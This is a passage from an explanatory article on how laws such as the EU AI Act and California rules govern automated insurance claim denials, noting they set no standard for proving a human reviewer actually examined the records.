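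These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for health insurance, but it doesn't specifically mention denying a private insurance claim. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so PxDx might fall outside the Act.

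None of these laws specifies how to prove that a review took place. They set no minimum time, require no log of the records the reviewer opened, and don't explain what would count against a signature. The closest requirement is in the AI Act, and it applies only to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, and the system's log must identify them. The log could look the same even if neither person had studied the two faces.

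California's list of what the reviewer must consider may be the most useful in a dispute. If the log shows that a doctor denied a claim and nobody had opened the patient's history, the insurer has to explain how she considered it. But if she opened it for 40 seconds, the law gives the patient's lawyer no way to tell whether she read it.
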